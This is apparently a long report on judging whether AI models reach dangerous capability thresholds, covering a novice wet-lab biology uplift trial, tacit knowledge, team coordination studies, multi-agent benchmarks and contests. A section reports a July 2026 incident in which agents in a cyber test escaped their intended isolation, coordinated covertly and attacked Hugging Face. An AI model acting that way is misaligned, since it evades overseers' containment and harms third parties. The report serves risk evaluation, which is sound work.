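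The researchers also set one milestone for each task, and the one for virus production is an example of the problem with fixed milestones described in the previous section. In the model group, 14 people succeeded at virus production, but only 10 reached the milestone that was supposed to show partial progress. The researchers had lowered the threshold for success after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, which probably contributed to the mismatch.

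### The product of the three task rates

The trial is a rare chance to check the multiplicative model against the results of people doing practical work. The table shows the success rates for the core tasks, with counts calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55.3% (42 of 76) | 68.8% (53 of 77) |
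| Molecular cloning | 18.4% (14 of 76) | 15.6% (12 of 77) |
| Virus production | 11.8% (9 of 76) | 18.2% (14 of 77) |
| Product of the three rates | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Completed all three tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Multiplying the three rates predicts about one completion in the internet group and one or two in the model group, but there were five in the internet group and four in the model group. Averaging the rates gives 29% and 34%, which are much too high. In each group, the actual completion rate was between the product and the lowest of the three rates, as expected when participants who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at another.

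The rules of the trial explain part of the gap. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the 11.8% rate for virus production already includes everyone who failed at cell culture as a failure. Multiplying it by the cell culture rate counts those failures twice. Among participants who succeeded at cell culture, 21% of the internet group (9 of 42) and 26% of the model group (14 of 53) succeeded at virus production. Using these rates instead raises the products to 2.2% and 2.8%.

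Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between participants. In the internet group, five of the nine people who succeeded at virus production also succeeded at molecular cloning, compared with nine of the other 67. The model group showed a similar but weaker pattern, with four of 14 compared with eight of 63. Hong and colleagues found that statistical models that allowed skill to vary between participants predicted the results much better. People who did well on a test of nonverbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture.

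Poor attendance has the same effect, because people who leave early tend to fail everything. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the simple product was still too low, but by a smaller factor. It was 1.9% for the internet group and 3.0% for the model group, compared with actual rates of 7.8% and 6.3%.

Participants could work on cell culture and molecular cloning at the same time, so hours spent on one were unavailable for the other. This could make success at both less common than expected from their separate rates. But a delay in cell culture left less time for virus production. Half of the model group had completed cell culture by day 31, while the internet group took until day 45 to reach that point. The model group's higher success rate at virus production may therefore come partly from an earlier start rather than from better advice on virus production.

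The product also predicted that the model group would complete the core sequence about 60% more often than the other group, but it did so 21% less often. There were only nine completions in total, so this reversal could easily be due to chance. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, makes the same point about small numbers in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* It also calls the core success rate "a product" of the success rates for each task, but that is exact only if those rates are conditional.

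Before the trial, Hong and colleagues made their own stage-based estimate to decide how many people to recruit. They used pilot simulations to set a success rate for each task and assumed a correlation of 0.4 between cell culture and virus production. They predicted 18.8% for the internet group and 40.4% for the model group. Both predictions were far too high, even though the calculation allowed for dependence between tasks.

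The main error was in the task rates. The researchers had assumed that 85.5% of the model group would succeed at molecular cloning, but only 15.6% did. For virus production, they had assumed 63%, but the observed rate was 18.2%. Their cell culture estimate for the internet group, 53%, was almost exactly right. Simply multiplying the observed rates gave a result that was too low, while a more careful calculation from assumed rates gave one that was much too high. In this case, measuring the success rate at each stage mattered more than choosing the best rule for combining the rates.

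Participants could also complete the core sequence without carrying out a whole project from start to finish. For safety, the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate and supplied important starting materials for virus production, so participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next. In the internet group, four of the nine people who succeeded at virus production had failed to complete the core sequence, and in a real project their earlier failure might have stopped them. The trial also excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

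### From single novices to teams

The trial cannot show how much AI would help a team, whether of experts or novices. Participants had to work alone, so they could not divide the work by skill or ask a colleague to check a result. The trial's counts allow a rough estimate of how much teamwork might matter.

Suppose three randomly chosen participants from the same group form a team, and the team completes a task whenever at least one member would have completed it alone. About 22% of teams in either group would then complete the core sequence, more than three times the rate for individuals. The model group's disadvantage disappears because its successes at molecular cloning and virus production were spread across more people. Real teams could do better by sharing what they learned or worse by communicating poorly, and each member would still need time and equipment.

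The novices also had only 156 hours to learn, and many did not use the models fully. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image, although images can help a model identify a problem. But using the models more did not predict success at cell culture, so more prompting alone might not have helped.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The models it tested are also now out of date. Participants began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 in August, when much of the trial was over.

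Forecasters still treated the result as informative. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the result was known. The median forecasts for completing the core sequence were 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, although 30 people kept the same estimate and nine raised it.

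The forecasters also expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7% of the model group would complete the core sequence if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts deserve some caution, because many experts in the earlier survey had expected AI to take at least five years longer than it did to match virologists on the VCT. Forecasters overestimated practical results and underestimated written ones, so neither record is a good basis for predicting how the gap between the two kinds of results will change.

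### Later trials

Developers have continued to run uplift trials, but the published ones mostly assess written plans. In an earlier Anthropic trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which they did not have to carry out. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

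The April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview reports two further trials, one on writing a virology protocol and the other on planning a catastrophic biological scenario. In the virology trial, protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card. No participant produced a complete protocol. In the planning trial, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

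Counting critical failures can show improvement before anyone succeeds. If failures occurred independently and at the same average rate for everyone, the chance of writing a protocol with none would be about 0.14% at an average of 6.6 failures, 1.4% at 4.3 and 14% at two. A trial that recorded only complete successes would probably miss the tenfold increase from 0.14% to 1.4%. These percentages are only illustrative because real participants differ in skill, and the worse result for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5 suggests that the averages are noisy.

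The participants in these trials are more like expert teams than those in the laboratory trial, because some had advanced training. In a comparison reported in the Mythos Preview system card, biologists with PhD-level training earned 64% of the available marks with AI models and 37% with the internet alone. But a grader has to judge from the text whether a protocol would work, and the laboratory trial shows how wrong such judgements can be even when specialists have thought carefully about each task.

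OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made one molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. The study was not an uplift trial, and greater efficiency does not mean that someone is 79 times as likely to succeed. Still, it shows that a model can produce a practical improvement in the same broad area where novices gained nothing measurable from AI help.

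No published trial appears to have tested AI help for experts or teams at the laboratory bench. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, estimates that it cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for the biology benchmark LAB-Bench. He recommends running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers can apply to every new model.

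### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The gap between written scores and laboratory results is central to a dispute over tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to write down. A model could answer every written question correctly and still not help novices much if a lack of tacit knowledge is what stops them, but accurate written guidance could be enough for a determined novice if that lack is a minor obstacle.

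Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these cases they identify what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that language models can put those elements into words. They also questioned three 2024 models about recovering a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

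Their examples show that written information can sometimes be enough, but not how often. A case study of someone who succeeded leaves out the people who tried and failed, and skill in chemistry may be easier to acquire alone than skill in biology. The authors judged the instructions from their conversations with models to be good, but nobody followed them in a laboratory. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, by contrast, saw practical skill as a constraint.

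Hong and colleagues' trial supports the second view in one respect. About 95% of the novices with access to models failed to complete the core sequence, even though those models had outscored most virologists on a written test. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that they learned some skills more easily by watching than by reading. Parry and colleagues surveyed only 17 virologists, who had expected 30% of novices to succeed with the internet alone. These virologists may have underestimated how much of their own skill was tacit.

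Other results fit Brent and McKelvey's argument better. Specialists had expected cell culture to be difficult without a mentor, because it depends on careful technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Molecular cloning was much harder for the novices, partly because they needed a correct analysis and the right materials, and the models often got both wrong. Better models could correct these errors of explicit knowledge without teaching anyone a manual skill.

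The low completion rate therefore does not show that tacit knowledge was the bottleneck. A trial could test this by giving a third group complete, correct instructions for the same harmless tasks. If those participants still failed, information would not be the main problem. If most succeeded, the earlier failures would look more like a weakness of mid-2025 models, and the earlier results would be less reassuring about later models.

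A team with experienced laboratory staff has much of the tacit knowledge that novices lack and can recognise a bad suggestion before wasting time on it. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may explain why trained researchers have reported better results from working with AI. If so, the trial could overstate how much AI helps the average novice outside the trial, who is not given a laboratory. It could also understate how much AI helps a team that is missing one specialist.

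Righetti thinks researchers should start developing trials with expert teams now, even though they will be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and the work would need stricter oversight. Success would also be difficult to measure, because a team working on a new design has no established result to match, whereas staff in the novice trial could compare each sample with a known standard.

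## What coordination adds in human teams and groups of AI agents

Research on human groups suggests that predictions of a team's results based on its members' individual skills can be badly wrong, even when every skill has been tested. Groups waste some of their members' ability, and occasionally they achieve more than any member could alone. Groups of AI agents also waste ability, partly for different reasons.

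### Steiner's account of group performance

In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks by how a group's result depends on its members. In an additive task, such as shovelling snow, the result is the sum of everyone's work. In a disjunctive task, such as a puzzle with one right answer, one member's success is enough, so the best member determines the result. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain roped together, the weakest member determines the result. Steiner also described discretionary tasks, in which members choose how much weight to give each contribution, for example by averaging their guesses of a room's temperature.

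The type of task determines the group's potential, which is what it could achieve by using its members' abilities perfectly. Steiner's rule is

actual productivity = potential productivity − losses from faulty process

The losses come from poor coordination, such as people pulling a rope at different moments, and from weak motivation, such as someone leaving the work to others.

Suppose three people can solve 60%, 40% and 30% of a set of puzzles, and their successes are independent. The group's potential is the share of puzzles that at least one of them can solve, which is 83% (1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7). If the group solves 70%, it scores 10 percentage points above its best member but 13 points below its potential. Whether teamwork helped or hurt therefore depends on which of the two the group is compared with.

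An evaluator calculates Steiner's potential by putting the specialists' scores into a combining rule. If teamwork could only reduce performance below this potential, an AI system that matched every specialist would do at least as well as the team, provided it coordinated its own work at least as well. That inference is weaker if specialists also gain from working together, for example by teaching one another or trying harder alongside good teammates.

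According to research reviewed in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), human teams can match their best member if they know who that is and if a member with the right answer can show that it is right. If they don't know who the expert is, they usually beat only their average member. A team of specialists with known qualifications meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because nobody can prove in advance that an untested design will work.

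### A general factor in group performance

Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they summarise this pattern as a single factor called general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups. In one study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks of varying complexity. In another, 152 groups of two to five people solved puzzles, negotiated, made moral decisions and brainstormed.

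Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation between groups in the first study. The factor correlated only weakly with members' intelligence, at 0.15 for the group's average and 0.19 for its most intelligent member, or about 2% and 4% of the variation. Groups scored higher when their members were better at reading other people's emotions and took more equal turns in conversation.

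Other psychologists dispute both parts of this result. Credé and Howardson (2017) re-examined data from this and later studies and concluded that the evidence for a general group factor was weak. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*. They found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, which also predicted how groups did on tasks not used to measure it. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, how a group collaborated was about twice as important as its members' skill for predicting the factor.

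This is better evidence than the first two studies, but it is not an independent check, since Woolley co-wrote both papers. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) later analysed a dataset with the same numbers of studies, people and groups, and favoured a three-part structure of memory, attention and reasoning. They acknowledge that researchers still disagree about what the factor consists of.

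Estimates of how much of the difference between groups members' ability accounts for range from about 2% to 80%. This range is a practical problem for evaluators, even if they don't need to settle whether groups have a general intelligence. Measurement error could explain some of the gap. If only half of the variation in scores on each of two tests reflected real differences, a true correlation of 0.30 between the abilities would appear as 0.15.

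None of these studies examined expert teams. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups, gave them short tasks that most adults can attempt, and measured general ability rather than specialist skill. Taking turns in conversation can't make up for the lack of a necessary specialist. The studies therefore don't show that collaboration matters twice as much as skill in a cyber attack or a weapons programme, but they do suggest that two teams with equally good specialists could perform very differently.

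### Moving people between teams

A team's success doesn't show which members made the difference. To separate the members' contributions, Weidmann and Deming, in *Team Players* (2021), tested everyone alone and used the scores to predict how any team of them would do. They then randomly assigned each person to several teams and compared each team's result with the prediction.

Suppose a person's first team scores six points more than predicted. A teammate or luck might explain the difference. If the same person's next three teams, with different partners, score four, seven and five points more than predicted, those explanations become much less likely. Averaging a person's results over random partners isolates what that person adds to a team beyond their own measured skill.

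The method needs tasks that are comparable for individuals and groups. Weidmann and Deming write in their supplement that they chose tasks they could give to both with only minor changes. They used three of them, on optimisation, memory and shapes, to make the estimates, and a cryptography task as a check.

Some people consistently raised their teams' performance above the prediction. These team players scored higher on a standard test of social intelligence but did not differ from other people in IQ, personality, education or gender. Weidmann and Deming estimate that social skills improve a team's performance about as much as IQ does. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of social skills, because their measure of social skills includes the team player effect, which comes from team results. They also found suggestive evidence that team players make their teammates try harder.

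If extra effort is the main mechanism, it may not carry over to AI agents, which have no obvious equivalent of a colleague who stops trying. But the experimental design carries over well. An evaluator could put copies of one agent into many groups with randomly chosen partners, predict each group's result from solo scores, and record how far the actual result differs from the prediction. Recruiting hundreds of people for such a study is slow, but an evaluator can run hundreds of groups of agents for the price of the computing power.

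### Complex tasks and simple parts

Whether a group is worth having also depends on the task. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) had individuals and groups assign students to rooms at several levels of complexity. They defined complexity by how many components a task has and how much those components depend on one another. When they do depend on one another, moving one student may mean moving several others.

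On complex versions of the task, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. On simple versions they had no such advantage. MIT Sloan reports that Almaatouq advises managers who want a workable solution in the least time to give complex problems to a group and simple ones to people working independently. A group that matches the fastest individual still uses several people's labour, so these results are about speed and efficiency over elapsed time, not total effort.

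This creates a problem for tests of separate skills. When an evaluator divides a project into stages, each stage has fewer parts than the whole, and the test leaves out the connections between stages. Almaatouq and colleagues' evidence suggests that individuals do relatively well under those conditions. An AI system that beats every specialist stage by stage has therefore beaten them on the kind of work for which people need a team least. A specialist's score on an isolated stage could be a fair measure of the specialist and still understate what the team would achieve on the connected project.

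The size of this effect for expert teams is unknown, and a room-assignment puzzle is very different from a cyber attack. An evaluator could measure the effect by giving the same project to specialists who each work on a separate stage and to a team that works on the whole project. In cybersecurity, the evaluator could run both tests on a simulated network.

### The management of past weapons programmes

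Historical evidence on coordination in weapons work comes mainly from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2012 article that she developed into a book in 2014. She argues that a biological weapons programme's success depends on things that are hard to count, such as how its leaders organise the work, manage the staff and shape relations between them. These can speed up or hold back a programme, whatever its budget.

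For the book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied archives on state and terrorist programmes. She identifies a lack of specialised knowledge as the greatest barrier. But hiring people who have it is not enough, because the organisation also has to retain the knowledge and pass it on. In a comment on the publisher's page, Janne Nolan describes the book as an account of how knowledge can be "diluted or lost" for organisational, political and economic reasons.

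The comparison between large and small programmes bears most on AI thresholds. Ouagrham-Gormley finds that the organisational factors that constrained much larger state programmes also constrained South Africa's programme and the Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy makes the problem worse because people in a hidden programme can't talk freely to outsiders or even to one another, so knowledge spreads slowly. The physician Amesh Adalja, reviewing the book in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), agrees that bad management caused difficulties in even the most capable programmes. He also notes that her thesis is only that large-scale production is likely only in certain contexts, not that it could never happen.

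A handful of programmes is weak evidence for a general rule, though. Even if five comparable groups had all tried and failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 45%, because five failures in a row would then happen about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). The known cases are also not a random sample. Historians learn most about programmes that were exposed, investigated or abandoned, so well-managed secret programmes are the most likely to be missing.

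Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A struggling programme may have poor management, too few skilled people and unreliable equipment at once, and a historian can't rerun it with better managers. Scientists looking back on a failure may also prefer to blame their superiors. Evidence from within one programme, such as a change in results after a reorganisation that kept the same staff, would be more convincing than a comparison between programmes that differ in almost everything.

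Still, Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is plausible enough to affect how to interpret a threshold about scarce expertise. If a programme's main problem is that its experts can't work together, an AI system that replaces one expert may help less than its test scores suggest. A system that lets a much smaller group do the work could help more, since fewer people would have to share knowledge in secret and less would be lost when someone left. Tests of the system's biological knowledge alone can't distinguish these cases.

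### One model with many specialisms

Human teams exist largely because no one person can master every skill. A general-purpose model may have all the specialist skills at once, so some hand-offs between people disappear. The part of the system that plans an operation can use everything the reconnaissance part found, as long as the record fits in the model's context window.

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) converted groups of specialised agents into one agent with a library of skills to choose from. The single agent performed almost as well as the groups, while running faster and using far fewer tokens. But once the library grew past a certain size, the agent got worse at choosing the right skill, more because some skills resembled one another than because of the library's size alone. Arranging the skills in a hierarchy helped, much as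 departments help a large organisation.

Replacing a team with copies of one model also has a drawback, because the copies are likely to share the same errors. Suppose one agent gives the right answer 80% of the time. A majority vote of three such agents would be right about 90% of the time if they erred independently, but only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent, if they all made the same mistakes.

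Copies of a model probably share some of their errors but not all. Suppose every copy fails on the same 10% of problems and their other errors are independent. Three copies would then reach 87%, and no number of copies could get past 90%. The size of this overlap can't be measured from solo test scores, so an evaluator has to check whether copies fail on the same problems, as with repeated attempts by one agent.

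Shared errors are especially harmful when one copy of a model checks another's work. A human reviewer with different training may notice a mistake because it conflicts with something the author never learned, whereas a copy has learned the same things as the author. Copies may still catch errors that vary from run to run, but they are a weaker safeguard than the same number of independent specialists.

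### One agent against several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups under controlled conditions. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, in 260 combinations of model, task and set-up. Besides the single agent, they tested four kinds of group:

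- independent agents, which worked separately before the system joined their outputs without comparing them
- a centralised group, in which one agent divided the work and checked the results
- a decentralised group, in which agents debated as equals
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct contact between the other agents

The table shows the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark, and the relative change for the best and worst kind of group.

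| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

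The change averaged −0.3% across all groups and benchmarks, but individual results varied widely. On the financial tasks, the centralised group raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Its coordinator could send one agent to read company filings, another to read the news and a third to assess operations, then combine their findings.

PlanCraft is different because each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up an object's recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The groups assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. They used their budget on messages about a task that needed only a few actions.

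Kim and colleagues conclude that sequential dependence, rather than difficulty in general, makes groups do badly, which fits the two extreme cases in the table. The stages of a cyber attack or weapons pathway are largely sequential, but much of the work within a stage, such as examining many possible weaknesses in a network, divides easily. Groups of agents would therefore not necessarily be bad at such projects. The results suggest that a sensible arrangement would use many agents within some stages and one continuous line of control between stages.

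Independent agents, which did not communicate with each other, did worst overall. They succeeded in 37.0% of tasks, compared with 46.6% for a single agent, 46.3% for centralised groups and 47.7% for decentralised ones. Kim and colleagues explain that isolated agents repeat errors that nobody corrects. They report that such groups amplified errors 17.2 times, but this figure is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The independent agents' failure rate was only about 1.2 times the single agent's (63.0% compared with 53.4%).

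Mixing different models to reduce shared errors didn't help much in a preliminary test of 13 mixed groups on the web research benchmark. Centralised mixed groups scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed groups gained two points, mostly thanks to their stronger members. The weaker models' lower ability apparently outweighed the benefit of making different mistakes.

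Kim and colleagues also tried to predict performance statistically. A model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents together explained 36% of the variation in results held back for testing. Adding everything they had measured about coordination raised this to 37%. They were much better at predicting which arrangement would work best, and did so correctly for 87% of held-out cases. A developer who knew how capable a model was could therefore make a good guess at how to organise copies of it, but only a poor guess at how often the group would succeed.

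One of their rules of thumb is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Groups would then add least to the strongest systems, which could matter for safety. But the evidence comes from six benchmarks, and the statistical relationship behind the rule weakened when the researchers corrected for that small number. The rule also depends on performance on the task being hard to improve further, and an attacker would choose tasks for other reasons.

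The fixed budget is a bigger limitation. Every arrangement had an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, so a group of four had to share the tokens that a single agent could use for its own thinking. AISI, by comparison, allowed 100 million tokens for one run on its simulated corporate network, about 20,000 times as many. Matched budgets are the right way to test whether coordination is efficient, but someone planning an attack might care more about whether it works at all, and would pay for ten agents if they could succeed where one could not.

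### Compromise and conflicting code

Pappu and colleagues tested whether AI groups defer to their experts. Four models each gave an answer, discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted. In one set of tasks, taken from research on human teams, the group ranked items by usefulness for survival after an accident, and the researchers gave some members the expert's reasoning. In the other, groups of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered difficult benchmark questions on which different models did best.

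The groups scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member on the benchmarks. These percentages are relative, so if the best member answered 60% of questions correctly, a 41.1% loss would leave the group at about 35%. Telling the group who the expert was helped only a little. The groups fell short mainly because members compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's. In Steiner's terms, they treated a disjunctive task as a discretionary one, averaging their opinions when they needed to find the member who was right. Larger groups compromised more and did worse.

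The same habit also protected the group when the researchers told one member to sabotage it. The result hardly changed, because the others diluted bad advice as well as good.

Part of the loss comes from deciding the final answer by majority vote among equals, which meant that an expert who was right alone had to persuade colleagues who were wrong. A developer could avoid this by letting the best-qualified model decide, as real organisations often do when they give specialists authority over their own field. The experiment shows that capable models don't organise themselves well by default, but it doesn't show how well they would do in a structure designed for them.

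Groups can also fail when they combine their work. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks drawn from 12 software libraries. Each agent had to add one feature to the same program. The features were compatible, but in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions changed overlapping code, so the agents had to agree on who would change what. They worked on separate machines and could message each other at any time. When both had finished, the researchers merged the agents' code and tested both features.

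Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features itself. Across all five models tested, pairs did 30% worse on average. The solo agent also had to get both features right, so the gap reflects the difficulty of working together rather than a lack of programming skill. Sending messages reduced direct conflicts between the partners' changes but did not raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, broke agreements and misjudged what their partners were doing.

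Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this decline would happen even without coordination problems, because more agents had more features to get right. If the pair's 68.6% came from two independent features, each would work 83% of the time, and four would all work 47% of the time, well above the observed 30.0%.

Khatua and colleagues contrast these results with human teams, which usually get more done when they add a member, but did not test human pairs on the same tasks. The test was also harsher than normal software work because neither agent could try out the merged code and fix it, which is how programmers usually discover that their changes conflict. Even so, the pairs succeeded about half as often as solo tests of these agents would have predicted.

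### The July incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a difficult cyber test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR (2026), which investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that roughly 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them later joined the attack.

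According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents also formed a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others, and the group developed rules for managing itself. When the agent that had started the message board was running out of computing budget, it passed its accumulated work to a successor with more budget left. Ouagrham-Gormley describes programmes that lost knowledge when people left or could not talk to one another. Software agents can leave a complete written record, but a successor still has to find and understand the useful parts.

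Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents and found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Their formula predicts about 157 turns for a group of ten, compared with seven for a single agent. CooperBench used at most four agents. In July, a group more than a hundred times as large organised itself without being instructed to. This is strong evidence that the earlier experiments do not show a fixed limit on what groups of agents can do.

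The incident does not show how much the coordination contributed, because nobody ran the same test with one agent and the same total budget, or with 1,200 agents that could not communicate. The number of messages measures only activity, and the agents in CooperBench also sent many messages that did no good. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were a small share, and some of the group's success may have come from the number of attempts rather than from the organisation. However, an evaluator who tested each of these agents alone would have had no reason to expect a hierarchy.

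### Contests with human teams

Direct contests compare an AI system with human teams under the same rules. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and the best human team solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system had the same problems and time limit as the students, and that an official judge assessed its answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, including one that no human team solved.

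OpenAI's entry was itself a kind of group. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said the company used several general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and an experimental one, and had not trained any of them specially for the contest (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system's first answer was correct for 11 problems, and it solved the hardest problem on its ninth submission.

A student team shares one computer, so its members have to agree on who uses it and when. The AI system had no such restriction and could presumably work on many problems at once, so equal time didn't mean equal resources. This hardly matters for learning what a system can achieve, because an attacker would have the same advantage. It matters more for a claim that the system has replaced the team at a similar cost.

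Hacking competitions offer a comparison closer to the cyber thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (2025), Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research described two capture-the-flag events open to AI entrants. AI teams finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one event and in the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other. Newer models would probably do better. But large open competitions attract many beginners, so a place in the top 10% doesn't establish that a system can match a professional team.

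These contests reward the kinds of work for which coordination matters least. The problems are separate and the score is the number solved, so the contest as a whole is an additive task. Each problem is disjunctive, because one person or model with the right solution is enough. A mistake on one problem doesn't affect the other 11, whereas an attack with 12 necessary stages fails if any one stage fails.

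The judge also catches errors, which a real team has to do for itself. OpenAI's system submitted eight wrong answers to the hardest problem, and each rejection showed that it had to try again. A team developing something new may not discover an error for months, and by then other work may depend on it. Human specialists are useful partly because they disagree with a result before anything has visibly gone wrong.

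A five-hour contest is too short to test the problems that Ouagrham-Gormley describes, such as losing staff, keeping secrets and preserving what people have learned. The contestants also don't have to choose a goal, obtain materials or deal with an opponent who changes the defences halfway through. A longer contest could include some of these challenges. Organisers could give human teams and AI systems the same simulated network for several weeks, have defenders respond to what they find, and replace some members of each team partway through.

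## Deciding whether a capability threshold has been reached

A developer usually has to judge a new model from scores on some individual stages, a few complete runs and the opinions of specialists. This evidence can more easily show that the model falls short of a threshold than that it has reached one. If an attack has five necessary stages, a model that fails at one of them can't complete the attack. But a model that passes tests of all five might still be unable to link the stages together, and the tests might not cover everything an attacker has to do.

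### Ruling out and ruling in

A low score shows that a system can't complete a stage only if the test drew out its full ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers try to draw it out by giving agents scaffolding (extra software, prompts and tools), including direct access to hacking tools. They have no standard way of doing this, so a score of zero may be stronger evidence of inability from one developer than from another. Developers also test models before adding safeguards, because a model that refuses a task could look unable to do it.

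The stage must also be unavoidable, so an evaluator should look for other routes before relying on the failure.

Even then, the failure matters only if no person or tool can supply the missing skill. That is a reasonable assumption for an agent working alone but often a poor one for an expert team. Suppose a system succeeds at three necessary stages 90%, 80% and 0% of the time, so it can never finish alone. A team with rates of 90%, 10% and 90% succeeds 8% of the time without the system, and 65% of the time if it uses the system only for the middle stage. The system's failure at the last stage doesn't affect this result because the team does that stage itself.

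To rule out uplift, an evaluator has to show that the system adds little at the stages where the team is weak, which requires scores for both the team and the system.

If a threshold is about a single stage, like part of OpenAI's Critical level, a score on that stage can establish that a model has reached it. But one of Meta's cyber thresholds requires the automated compromise of an entire corporate-scale network that follows best security practice, which only complete runs can show directly.

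When a system passes every stage test but nobody has seen it finish the whole task, the developer can no longer rule the capability out. The developer can still add safeguards at that point instead of waiting for a complete run.

### What a record of failures proves

Developers often want to rule out a danger because a model failed every test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much evidence such a record provides. It uses results from 2024, when Phuong and colleagues tested two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 on a task with four milestones. Each model made ten attempts at every milestone from a prepared state and failed all 40.

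Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance that the agent completes the task in actual use. The number of attempts for which the record supports that limit, at 97.5% confidence, depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. An attempt is one try at one milestone, not a complete run.

| What a failure erases | Attempts covered |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof |
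| Only the failed attempt | 10 |

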